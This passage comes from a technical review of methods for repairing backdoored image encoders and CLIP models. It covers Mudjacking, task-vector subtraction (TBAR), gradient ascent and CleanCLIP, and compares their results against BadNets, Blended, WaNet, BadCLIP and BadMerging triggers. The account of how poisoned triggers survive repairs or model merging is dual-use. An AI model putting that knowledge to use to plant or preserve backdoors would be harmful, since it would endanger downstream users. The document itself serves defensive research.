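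The two poisoned models did less well. They lost 2.2 and 2.5 points of clean accuracy, and their accuracy on triggered inputs stayed well below their remaining clean accuracy. The gap is largest for the attack by Carlini and Terzis, with 41.53% accuracy on triggered inputs and 49.26% on clean ones. Out of 1,000 triggered images, the model still assigns about 50 to the target class, labels 415 correctly and gives 534 some other wrong label. On 1,000 clean images, it makes about 507 errors in total.

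The trigger therefore causes roughly 77 extra errors per 1,000 pictures, and the target class can account for at most 50 of them. In the rest, the trigger still makes the model answer wrongly, though not with the attacker's answer. The patch may hide part of the object, or the encoder may still react to the patch. Liu and colleagues describe accuracy on triggered inputs as close to clean accuracy in every setting, which somewhat overstates the result in this row.

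It is hard to say why these two models were more difficult to repair than OpenAI's, because the attack, the model and the task all differed. Liu and colleagues also repaired an encoder trained only on images and attacked with CorruptEncoder, and tested it on the same 100 categories. Clean accuracy hardly changed (61.68% before the repair, 61.76% after), and accuracy on triggered inputs was 57.64%. With the same attack and task, the repair lowered clean accuracy more on CLIP, so the difficulty does not come only from the number of categories.

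Accuracy on triggered images can also remain well below clean accuracy when the encoder is trained without captions and the test has fewer than 100 categories. After repair, an image-only encoder attacked with BadEncoder correctly classified 76.21% of clean house-number images but only 61.04% of triggered ones.

Oddly, clean accuracy on house numbers rose after the repair, by 3.4 points on CLIP and by 9.4 and 11.0 points on two picture-only encoders. The cause is unclear. The locality loss limits changes to the vectors only for pictures in the provider's clean set, which look little like photographs of digits. The digits' vectors may therefore have changed more, and in these tests the change helped. On another specialised task it might do harm, and the provider couldn't detect this from its own losses.

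### Simpler changes to the encoder

Liu and colleagues compared Mudjacking with five other ways of changing the encoder, again in the default set-up with the picture-only encoder.

Plain fine-tuning minimises only the effectiveness loss. Two variants also limit how far the weights may move. One sets an ℓ₂ limit on the overall change across all weights, and the other sets an ℓ∞ limit on the change to any single weight. Both limits were 0.01. After each step, the procedure pulls the weights back if they have passed the limit.

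Unlearning trains a classifier not to assign the attacker's label to triggered inputs. An encoder doesn't output labels, so Liu and colleagues used the similarity between the flagged and reference images instead.

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor may use parts of the network that are inactive on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues removed half of the channels (groups of units) that were inactive on the reference image. They then trained the encoder for 50 more passes on its original training data to regain lost accuracy.

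| Repair | Flagged image correct | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ₂ limit | Yes | 72.05% | 55.90% | 24.31% |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ∞ limit | Yes | 70.04% | 41.79% | 30.61% |
| Unlearning | Yes | 70.02% | 34.57% | 32.12% |
| Fine-pruning | No | 71.92% | 6.65% | 61.97% |
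| Mudjacking | Yes | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

The first four methods fix the error on the picture the client reported, but the attack still works on at least a third of the others. Limiting the ℓ₂ size of the change keeps clean accuracy 2.4 points higher than plain fine-tuning does, but also preserves more of the backdoor.

Unlike Mudjacking, these four methods use neither the recovered trigger nor the 50,000 clean images, so the comparison mostly measures the value of those two things. The ablation helps to separate their effects. Removing the generalizability loss leaves plain fine-tuning plus the locality loss, which uses the clean images but not the trigger. Compared with plain fine-tuning alone, this raises clean accuracy from 69.61% to 76.70% and accuracy on triggered inputs from 32.50% to 50.57%. Part of the reason may be that the reference image can no longer drift towards the target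 class. Adding the recovered trigger raises accuracy on triggered inputs to 73.38%.

In the ablation, adding the trigger to plain fine-tuning without the locality loss gives 48.50% clean accuracy, far worse than plain fine-tuning alone. A provider that trains against a trigger this way therefore also has to anchor the clean vectors.

Fine-pruning is the strongest competing method, and it doesn't need the trigger. It reduces the attack success rate to 6.65% but lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points. It failed on the flagged image, but that is only one image, and 38% of all triggered images were still misclassified after this repair. Its main drawback for the provider is that it requires further training on the original data. That was safe here because BadEncoder changes a finished encoder and leaves the training data clean, but after a poisoning attack the same data would contain the trigger.

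All of these comparisons use an encoder trained without captions. For CLIP, *CLIP-Inspector* provides some indirect evidence that the right trigger matters. It repairs CLIP models with learned text prompts by using a trigger reconstructed from the model. In its control experiments, fine-tuning on clean pictures alone lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 64.6%, and fine-tuning with a random pattern in place of the trigger still left it at 52.7%.

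### Repairing only the classifier

The client could also try to fix the problem itself, without changing the encoder. As described earlier, a retrained classifier labels only about one triggered image in nine correctly. AI-Lancet, a more elaborate method, compares a misclassified input with a correctly classified one, finds the neurons that seem responsible for the backdoor and adjusts them. Applied to the classifier, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.82%, with clean accuracy at 74.54%, but accuracy on triggered inputs was 11.31%, about the same as with retraining.

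A classifier that gives every triggered picture the same label can get at most one in nine right. *BEAGLE* (2023), which trains the classifier on pictures with the trigger pasted in, classified more than half of the triggered pictures correctly. It normally extracts the trigger from several triggered samples, but Liu and colleagues had only one, so they supplied the trigger and used only the repair step.

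The vectors of triggered pictures must therefore differ somewhat from one another. They keep traces of the real object, which a classifier can learn to use if it sees enough triggered examples. But even with a perfect copy of the trigger, this approach ended 14.5 points below Mudjacking, so imperfect recovery of the trigger does not explain the shortfall. Much of the information the classifier needs is missing from the vectors or hard to use.

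Repairing one classifier also protects only one client, because the encoder would still map triggered pictures to the wrong vectors for everyone else who uses the service.

### How many clean images, and from where

The locality and generalizability losses both depend on the provider's clean images. These images are fairly easy to collect because they need no labels, but the provider must be confident that they contain no triggers.

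Liu and colleagues varied the number of images for the picture-only encoder, which had been trained on the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Clean accuracy levelled off once the provider had more than about 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set. On the object-sorting task, the attack success rate and accuracy on triggered inputs levelled off at about the same point. On house numbers, the attack success rate settled with only 1%, but accuracy on triggered inputs kept improving as the set grew, so a provider that watched only the attack success rate would stop collecting images too early.

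For OpenAI's CLIP, 50,000 ImageNet pictures were enough, equivalent to 0.0125% of its 400 million training pairs, so the 10% figure is not a general rule.

The source of the pictures made little difference in the default set-up.

| Source of clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the encoder's training data) | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |
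| STL10 (same source as the client's task) | 76.60% | 2.71% | 72.82% |
| ImageNet | 75.88% | 2.44% | 72.24% |

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images in all three collections. The collections are also fairly similar, as they all contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other common things. The test does not show what happens when the provider has only everyday photographs and the client works with, say, medical scans.

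The ImageNet row is the most useful one for a defender. Liu and colleagues normally took the clean images from the encoder's own training data, except with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. They knew which images were clean, but a provider that has just discovered a poisoning attack does not, so a random sample of its training data could include poisoned images.

Poisoned pictures in V would work against the repair, because the locality loss keeps every picture's vector where the backdoored encoder put it and would therefore preserve the trigger's effect on them. If 0.5% of the training data were poisoned, a random sample of 50,000 pictures would contain about 250 poisoned ones. How much damage they would do is unknown, but the provider can avoid the risk by using a trusted collection from somewhere else. According to the table, this lowers clean accuracy by about 0.7 points.

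### After the repair

The locality loss keeps the clean vectors close to their old values, but not identical. A classifier trained on the old vectors may therefore have slightly misplaced boundaries, and Liu and colleagues note that the client may need to retrain it. They report results after repair for classifiers built on the repaired encoder, but none for a client that keeps its old classifier.

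A single client can retrain with little effort. It has to send its training pictures through the service again (5,000 for the object-sorting task and about 73,000 for house numbers) and then train a network of one or two layers. Retraining is more of a burden for a provider with many clients, because the repair changes every client's vectors, including those of clients who never encountered the trigger.

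Zero-shot classification compares pictures directly with captions and has no trained classifier that could adapt. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the backdoor as moving triggered pictures close to the target class's caption. In principle, Mudjacking should still undo this. The generalizability loss brings the triggered picture's vector back to that of its clean copy. The locality loss keeps the clean copy's vector near its old position, which is closest to the right caption if the clean copy was classified correctly.

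None of the three losses involves text, however, and small shifts in the image vectors can affect how pictures match captions. Suppose a clean picture's old and new vectors have a similarity of 0.97, as in the good repair above. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.97), or about 0.24. The picture's similarity to any caption could therefore change by up to 0.24, which could be enough to change which caption ranks first. A retrained classifier can adjust to a shift that affects all pictures in the same way, but the caption vectors do not change.

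Liu and colleagues report no zero-shot test, so it is unknown how much accuracy a repaired CLIP would lose on zero-shot classification, its best-known use. A provider that has both of CLIP's encoders could measure this before releasing the repair, without help from any client.

The CLIP results also cover only one type of image encoder, a convolutional network called ResNet50. Many CLIP models use a vision transformer instead, and Abdelraheem and colleagues tested their later repair method on one. Mudjacking could be applied to a transformer because it needs only feature vectors and gradients, which a transformer also provides, but there are no results showing how well it would work.

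These gaps appear to remain, since there seems to be no published test of Mudjacking on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026. Research on repairing CLIP has continued with other methods, such as the fine-tuning approach in *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026). *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) contains the one later test of Mudjacking that is easy to find. It used text-only language models, and Mudjacking often left much of the backdoor working.

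## Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Mudjacking trains the encoder until the trigger stops working. With TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic), which Abdelraheem and colleagues published in October 2025, the defender first trains the backdoored model to respond even more strongly to the trigger and records how the weights change. The defender then removes the backdoor by subtracting that change from the original weights in a single step.

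Subtracting the backdoor can work only if it has its own direction in weight space, so that removing it doesn't affect the rest of the model. Research on ordinary tasks gave some reason to expect such a direction.

### Task vectors

Listing all of a network's weights in a fixed order gives one long vector, θ. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on some task changes its weights from θ_pre to θ_task, and the difference is called a task vector:

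τ = θ_task − θ_pre

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of editing a model by adding a multiple of such a vector to its weights:

θ_new = θ_pre + ατ

A positive α strengthens the ability, and a negative α removes it. Abilities removed this way include producing toxic language and reading text in images.

It is not obvious that this should work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights and different tasks may rely on the same ones. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) gave a name, weight disentanglement, to the property that makes it possible. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on image x. In the version given by *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), a model has this property for K tasks if

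f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Kτ_K) = f(x; θ_pre + αᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to task i, and

f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Kτ_K) = f(x; θ_pre) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

Each vector affects the model's answers only on images from its own task. For example, adding a vector for reading digits should change the answers on digits but not on birds.

Real models have the property only approximately. For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures how far they fall short:

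ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σᵢ P[ f(x; θ_pre + αᵢτᵢ) ≠ f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ], with x drawn from task i

Here f is the predicted label. For each task, the formula takes the share of images whose label differs between a model with only that task's vector and a model with both vectors. The error is the sum of the two shares, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), CLIP's error is very low only in a small region around the pre-trained weights. Large edits are therefore risky. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) shows how the damage grows when task vectors from one model are used to remove ordinary tasks from another. With α at −0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the removed task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. With α at −1, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Beyond that, accuracy on all three fell at the same rate, so the edit was just making the model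 worse overall.

### Estimating the backdoor's direction

Abdelraheem and colleagues treat a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks: classifying clean images and giving triggered images the target label. If the two tasks are disentangled, the backdoored weights θ_b are the sum of θ_pre, a clean task vector and a backdoor vector, and the defender needs to subtract only the backdoor vector.

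With a clean copy of the model, finding that vector would be easy. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned a clean and a backdoored model on the same task and took the difference between their weights. A defender who has just caught a triggered image has no clean copy, so TBAR estimates the vector from the backdoored model alone:

1. Collect triggered images and label every one with the target class. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this the forget set.
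2. Train a copy of the backdoored model on the forget set, which changes its weights from θ_b to θ_b+t.
3. Take the difference, τ̂ = θ_b+t − θ_b. This is the trigger vector.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the backdoored model: θ_repaired = θ_b − ατ̂.
5. Repeat step 4 with different values of α, test each result on validation images, and keep the best.

Step 2 makes the backdoor stronger, which should mostly change the weights that link the trigger to the label. The images in the forget set show all kinds of objects and have only the trigger and the label in common, so the easiest way for training to fit them better is to strengthen that link.

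Including clean images with correct labels would spoil the estimate, because training on them would also strengthen ordinary classification, and the subtraction would then remove some of that ability. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested forget sets that mixed clean and triggered images, and the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success rate consistently improved as the share of triggered images rose.

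For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the first for ordinary classification and the second for the backdoor, with starting values of (1.0, 0.8). Training on triggered images changes them to (1.02, 1.2), so the trigger vector is (0.02, 0.4).

| α | Repaired weights | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.8) | Untouched |
| 1 | (0.98, 0.4) | Half remains |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.0) | Gone |
| 3 | (0.94, −0.4) | Overshot |

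Subtracting the vector once only halves the backdoor, because the extra training moved the second weight by 0.4, while the attacker had moved it by 0.8. The defender doesn't know the attacker's figure, so they have to find α by testing. Each subtraction also shifts the first weight by 0.02, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In a real model, the backdoor's direction spans many weights, but the calculation is the same.

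Testing another value of α requires no further training, and the value does not have to be exact. In tests with WaNet, the warping attack, a value 10% above or below the best one changed clean accuracy by less than 0.4 points and had a negligible effect on the attack success rate.

### Results on single-task classifiers

The main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Abdelraheem and colleagues kept the text encoder fixed and fine-tuned the image encoder on SUN397 (397 kinds of scene), CIFAR100 (small pictures in 100 classes) or ImageNet, after poisoning 3% of the training images. The target class was "river" for SUN397 and "orange" for the other two. The defender had 2,000 images with the attacker's real trigger. All results are averages over four runs.

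| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNets | 74.43% | 70.68% | 91.40% | 1.25% |
| SUN397, Blended | 74.72% | 73.36% | 99.92% | 0.00% |
| SUN397, WaNet | 74.71% | 73.31% | 99.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR100, BadNets | 88.77% | 85.61% | 99.96% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR100, Blended | 88.71% | 85.17% | 99.98% | 0.18% |
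| CIFAR100, WaNet | 88.66% | 87.61% | 99.72% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 67.23% | 63.85% | 93.56% | 1.96% |
| ImageNet, Blended | 67.50% | 66.06% | 99.91% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 67.64% | 65.77% | 99.86% | 0.00% |

The attacks almost stop working, and clean accuracy falls by 2.3 points on average. BadNets, which uses a visible patch, is the hardest to remove. Its success rate on SUN397 averages 1.25% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 2.37 points, which means that the rate was nearly 5% in one run and almost zero in the others. A defender repairs a model once, so the worst run matters as much as the average.

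Abdelraheem and colleagues also report the share of accuracy the model kept after the repair, about 96% on average. This understates the loss, because pre-trained CLIP could already do much of the task. On ImageNet it scored 59.58% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the data poisoned with patches raised this to 67.23%, and the repair lowered it to 63.85%, so the model lost 44% of what it had gained. On CIFAR100, where fine-tuning had added 26 points, the model lost 12% of the gain.

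The experiments also favour the defender. Three per cent of the training set is about 480 images for SUN397 and 1,350 for ImageNet, so the defender had more triggered examples than the attacker had used.

TBAR needs little computation. The extra training used the same settings as the original fine-tuning, which made at most 14 passes through its data. With 2,000 images, that means processing at most 28,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 10 million in Mudjacking's default set-up.

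Results on other kinds of encoder are more uneven. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional version of CLIP, removing patch backdoors lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points. The worst case was SUN397, where accuracy fell from 76.99% to 67.48% and the attack still worked on 5.11% of triggered images. Removing Blended or WaNet from the same encoder lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points. On DINO, a transformer trained on pictures without captions, the attack success rate fell to 0.11% or less, but removing either Blended or WaNet reduced clean accuracy by about five points.

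### How separate the backdoor is

To find out whether disentanglement explains these results, Abdelraheem and colleagues measured it directly. They took the trigger vector at the value of α that reduced the attack success rate to zero, and defined the clean vector as everything else that had changed since pre-training:

τ̂_c = (θ_b − θ_pre) − ατ̂

They then computed the disentanglement error for many combinations of the two vectors and plotted the results as heat maps. For all three attacks, the maps have a large region of low error.

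Part of this agreement follows from how the vectors were built. At full strength, the two vectors together give the backdoored model, and the clean vector alone gives the repaired one. On clean images, the error therefore measures only how often the two models disagree, which the accuracy figures had already suggested is rare.

The triggered images provide a stronger test. Their error is low only if the pre-trained model plus the trigger vector, without the clean fine-tuning, gives them the same labels as the full backdoored model does. The construction doesn't guarantee this, so a low error on these images is evidence that the vector contains a working backdoor.

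Pawlak and colleagues provide independent support. When they added larger and larger multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean CLIP model, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on clean images stayed level.

If disentanglement held exactly, the clean task vector would affect only clean images, so the repaired model would give the same output on a triggered image as the pre-trained model, f(x; θ_pre). On CIFAR100, its accuracy would then be about 62% on triggered images, compared with more than 85% on clean ones. Real models probably do better, since an image with a patch in the corner still looks much like a clean one, but this can't be confirmed without accuracy figures for triggered inputs.

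Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical, arguing in *From Parameters to Feature Space* that the parameters behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those a model needs for its clean tasks. Their evidence comes from model merging, where a developer adds the task vectors of several fine-tuned models to one pre-trained model to get one model that handles every task. An attacker who supplies one of those vectors can pass a backdoor to the merged model. The BadMerging attack does this with patches optimised to survive the merge.

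Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that Pawlak and colleagues had proposed for when the trigger is unknown. The defender plants a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, computes its vector, and subtracts that from the merged model in the hope that the unknown backdoor is similar enough to be removed too. In a merge of six tasks, this lowered BadMerging's success rate only from 98.42% to 64.18%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.62% to 42.85%. When Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models for the same 100-class ImageNet task, accuracy barely changed, but the attack success rate fell only from 84.01% to 66.83%.

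These failures may be better evidence about the choice of vector than about disentanglement, since the defender subtracted the vector of a different trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried TBAR on merged models infected with BadMerging. With one merging method, clean accuracy fell from 74.02% to 73.50% and the attack success rate ended at 0.14%. With another, clean accuracy fell from 74.96% to 74.54% and the attack success rate from 99.92% to 0.05%. The two groups merged different models, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that subtraction can work well on a merged model if the defender knows the trigger, but works poorly with a different trigger's vector.

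### Using one trigger vector on several models

A provider may have several models infected by the same attack. To test whether one vector could repair them all, Abdelraheem and colleagues took trigger vectors from the backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted them from the CIFAR100 and SUN397 models. Both had the same trigger as the ImageNet model. The CIFAR100 model also had the same target class, "orange", while the SUN397 model's target class was "river".

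| Model and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, BadNets | 88.82% | 84.59% | 99.93% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR100, Blended | 88.78% | 84.49% | 99.98% | 0.48% |
| CIFAR100, WaNet | 88.78% | 87.43% | 99.80% | 0.53% |
| SUN397, BadNets | 74.76% | 69.29% | 91.20% | 0.99% |
| SUN397, Blended | 74.81% | 62.91% | 99.85% | 5.08% |
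| SUN397, WaNet | 74.91% | 73.84% | 99.80% | 1.72% |

Five of the six repairs work nearly as well as those that use the model's own vector. The exception is Blended on SUN397, where clean accuracy falls by 11.9 points and the attack still succeeds about 5% of the time. Pre-trained CLIP scores 61.46% on SUN397, so this repair removed almost all the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. With a vector from the SUN397 model itself, the same repair lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

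WaNet transferred to SUN397 with hardly any loss, so the different target class can't be the whole explanation. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that a trigger vector links the trigger to wrong answers in general, not just to one label. Pawlak and colleagues found something similar when they added one backdoor's vector to strengthen another. The effect was strong between patches in different positions and weaker between different target classes or tasks. A provider could try a borrowed vector first, since it requires no new computation, but would have to check clean accuracy on each model.

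### Gradient ascent

There is a more direct way to use the same triggered examples. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a set of labelled images. Gradient ascent raises it, so the model gets worse at giving triggered images the target label:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the forget set and η is the learning rate. Gradient ascent had done poorly at removing backdoors from smaller models. On CLIP, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes through the forget set could match TBAR. With more passes, clean accuracy often dropped sharply, while TBAR's results stayed steady however long the training lasted. The instability was worse when the trigger was only an estimate.

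The TBAR paper attributes the method's stability to its fixed direction. A defender can subtract too much of the trigger vector, but the weights still move only along that vector. Gradient ascent picks a new direction at every step, so it is harder to predict where the weights will end up.

The loss itself suggests another reason. For an image whose label in the forget set is the target class, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, give the gradient with respect to the model's raw score z for each class:

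∂L/∂z_target = p_target − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

where p is the probability the model gives to a class. TBAR's training raises p_target towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and the process slows down by itself. Gradient ascent lowers p_target towards 0, and the gradient grows. At a probability of 0.99 its size is 0.01, and at 0.01 it is 0.99. The push is therefore strongest after the backdoor has gone, when any further change can only do harm. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the optimiser in these experiments rescales the gradients.

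The formula also shows how gradient ascent can move a backdoor to another class instead of removing it. Suppose a triggered picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0.90 for "truck", 0.08 for "ship" and 0.02 for "cat". One step of ascent lowers the score for "truck" in proportion to 0.10 and raises the scores for "ship" and "cat" in proportion to 0.08 and 0.02, so "ship" rises four times as much as the correct class. After enough steps, the model may classify triggered cats as ships. The attack success rate would then be zero, because it counts only "truck" predictions, even though the pictures are still misclassified.

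*Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls this trigger shifting and adds a penalty that adjusts the strength of the gradient ascent to keep it from going too far. Instead of using gradient ascent, Chapagain and colleagues train text classifiers to give a text the same answer and internal representation with and without the trigger, which is close to what Mudjacking does with images.

TBAR could in principle have the same problem. Its forget set contains only the attacker's label, so nothing in the procedure steers a triggered cat image back to "cat". Exact disentanglement would prevent a shift by restoring the pre-trained model's answer, but too large an α could overshoot it.

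### Earlier edits to parts of a network

Before TBAR, researchers had tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers by editing particular components. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) worked with convolutional filters, the small pattern detectors that make up much of an image network. Their method, COAR, repeatedly switches off random groups of filters and records how the model's output for a given picture changes. It then fits a linear regression to these records to score each filter's contribution to that output.

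They applied it to a small classifier, a ResNet-18, trained on ten-class data in which half of the airplane pictures had a blue square. Adding the square to test pictures lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pictures, each with and without the square, they looked for the filters whose scores differed most between the two versions. Setting 25 filters to zero, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on triggered pictures to 84% and changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most one point, which suggests that the backdoor in this network was concentrated in a few filters. The method is slow. Their main tests on a network of this kind used 50,000 random groups of filters for every picture.

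*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) edits the weights without training, using as few as two triggered pictures. The method runs the pictures through the network, averages the activity in each later layer, and rescales that layer's weights to weaken whatever was most active. On a ten-class task with "bird" as the target, this reduced the attack success rate from 94.53% to zero and clean accuracy from 70.5% to about 65.5%.

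The edited model no longer recognised any birds. Its accuracy on clean pictures of birds was 0.0%, which accounts for roughly the whole loss in clean accuracy. A short round of fine-tuning raised accuracy on birds to 42%, but the attack success rate rose to 9.79% and overall clean accuracy fell further, to 59.87%. The model evidently used the same weights to link both the trigger and real birds to the label "bird".

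TBAR might do the same kind of damage without anyone noticing, because Abdelraheem and colleagues report clean accuracy over all classes together. Misclassifying every picture of the target class would lower that figure by at most 1 point on CIFAR100, about a quarter of a point on SUN397 and a tenth of a point on ImageNet, well within the losses they measured. A defender who uses TBAR should test the target class separately.

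### From one flagged image to 2,000 examples

A defender who has caught a single triggered image could cut out the trigger and paste it onto 2,000 clean images, but nobody seems to have tested TBAR with a trigger obtained this way. Abdelraheem and colleagues used either the attacker's real trigger or one reconstructed from the model without any flagged image. TBAR worked with some of the reconstructed triggers, which suggests that it can tolerate an imperfect copy, but a cut-out trigger may have different kinds of errors.

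Having few examples is unlikely to be the obstacle. In a test with patches, larger forget sets brought no clear improvement, and Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that identifying exactly what to remove matters more than the amount of data. A defender with one good copy of the trigger may therefore do nearly as well as one with thousands of real triggered images.

A defender can copy a patch trigger by cutting out its pixels, but this doesn't work for Blended or WaNet. For those two of the three attacks in the main experiments, a single flagged image would not give the defender a forget set this way.

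Unlike Mudjacking, TBAR also requires every image in the forget set to have the target label, so the provider has to know that the client's classifier called the cat a "truck". Mudjacking's bug report leaves that label out, but the client could easily add it.

If the recovered trigger is incomplete, the model may respond to it only weakly. Training on it would then partly teach the model a new association between the recovered pixels and the target label instead of strengthening the attacker's, and subtracting the resulting weight change could leave much of the original backdoor in place. The defender can check for this before training by pasting the recovered pixels onto a few hundred clean images and counting how many get the target label. If only a few do, the vector of weight changes will probably point in the wrong direction.

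## Clean accuracy lost with and without triggered examples

TBAR needs triggered examples, which a defender can get only by catching an attack and isolating its trigger. Most methods for repairing CLIP don't need them. Some train the model further on clean data, and others estimate the trigger from the model itself. The value of triggered examples depends on how much more clean accuracy these methods lose than TBAR and how much of the backdoor they leave in place.

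The best evidence comes from Abdelraheem and colleagues, who tried repairs with and without triggered examples on the same backdoored models.

### Repairs compared on the same models

The researchers backdoored both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder for this test, whereas they had backdoored only the image encoder in their single-task experiments. They took 500,000 captioned images, added a trigger to 1,500 of them, and gave those 1,500 images captions that mention bananas. They then fine-tuned pre-trained CLIP models on the full set. Clean accuracy here is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the original CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 63.34%.

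Plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP used 100,000 clean image-text pairs. Plain fine-tuning repeats CLIP's ordinary training on these pairs, and the other two are variants of it. Gradient ascent and TBAR used 1,500 pairs with the attacker's real trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Repair of ViT-B/32 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69% / 84.48% | 61.39% / 99.67% | 61.32% / 93.12% |
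| Plain fine-tuning | 51.41% / 13.72% | 51.77% / 2.01% | 51.58% / 0.05% |
| RoCLIP | 50.02% / 47.91% | 51.84% / 6.40% | 48.26% / 0.04% |
| CleanCLIP | 51.41% / 4.11% | 51.02% / 0.05% | 51.09% / 0.04% |
| Gradient ascent | 59.89% / 7.95% | 59.92% / 0.01% | 58.71% / 0.04% |
| TBAR | 59.28% / 0.38% | 60.46% / 0.09% | 60.14% / 0.05% |

With BadNets, CleanCLIP lowers clean accuracy by 10.28 points and TBAR lowers it by 2.41, and TBAR also removes more of the backdoor. With Blended and WaNet, both methods remove almost all of the backdoor, but CleanCLIP again lowers clean accuracy by just over ten points, compared with about one point for TBAR.

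Gradient ascent, which uses the same triggered pairs as TBAR, loses between 1.5 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Since two quite different methods keep most of the accuracy when they have triggered examples, the advantage probably comes more from the examples than from TBAR's subtraction.

Removing a BadCLIP backdoor, which uses an optimised patch, lowers clean accuracy more. On ViT-B/32, TBAR lowers it from 61.41% to 56.58%, a loss of 4.8 points, and CleanCLIP lowers it to 51.82%.

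The larger ViT-L/14 shows how much harder BadCLIP is for a defender without the trigger.

| Repair of ViT-L/14 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89% / 99.93% | 74.76% / 99.94% | 74.76% / 99.80% | 74.83% / 99.97% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.65% / 58.04% | 69.26% / 14.28% | 70.73% / 37.74% | 71.16% / 93.31% |
| RoCLIP | 72.14% / 97.56% | 71.17% / 76.69% | 73.89% / 88.80% | 73.60% / 99.28% |
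| CleanCLIP | 68.99% / 1.38% | 69.29% / 0.27% | 70.63% / 0.07% | 70.56% / 73.63% |
| Gradient ascent | 74.08% / 0.00% | 73.42% / 0.00% | 73.17% / 0.02% | 73.20% / 0.02% |
| TBAR | 74.16% / 0.14% | 74.25% / 0.19% | 74.08% / 0.19% | 72.67% / 0.14% |

Against the three attacks other than BadCLIP, CleanCLIP works, but using triggered examples preserves about three to five points more clean accuracy. Against BadCLIP, CleanCLIP lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, and the attack still succeeds on nearly three quarters of triggered images. TBAR, which uses triggered examples, lowers it by 2.2 points, and the attack almost never succeeds. RoCLIP preserves more clean accuracy than CleanCLIP but leaves the backdoor largely intact.

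The test favours TBAR in one respect, because Abdelraheem and colleagues chose TBAR's scaling factor α using 5,000 labelled ImageNet images and then measured accuracy on ImageNet. They ran CleanCLIP with its recommended settings, including a learning rate ten times the one they used for TBAR.

On CIFAR100 and SUN397, TBAR lost less clean accuracy than fine-tuning on clean data. The ViT-B/32 model backdoored with BadNets scored 63.84% on CIFAR100 before any repair. CleanCLIP lowered this to 48.38% and RoCLIP to 40.77%, while with TBAR it was almost unchanged at 63.89%. On SUN397, CleanCLIP lost 6.7 points and TBAR lost 1.8. People use CLIP for many tasks that a defender never tests, so the ImageNet figures may understate how much clean-data fine-tuning reduces accuracy on them.

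### Points lost and percentage kept

Papers report the accuracy lost in a repair in different ways, which can make the same result look quite different. For BadNets on ViT-B/32, TBAR lowers clean accuracy from 61.69% to 59.28%. This can be reported as a loss of 2.41 percentage points, a loss of 3.9% of the earlier accuracy, or 96.1% of clean accuracy kept.

The attack had already lowered this model's clean accuracy by 1.65 points, so the losses are larger when measured against the original CLIP than against the backdoored model.

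| Starting model | CleanCLIP | TBAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (63.34%) | 11.93 points lost, 81.2% kept | 4.06 points lost, 93.6% kept |
| Backdoored CLIP (61.69%) | 10.28 points lost, 83.3% kept | 2.41 points lost, 96.1% kept |

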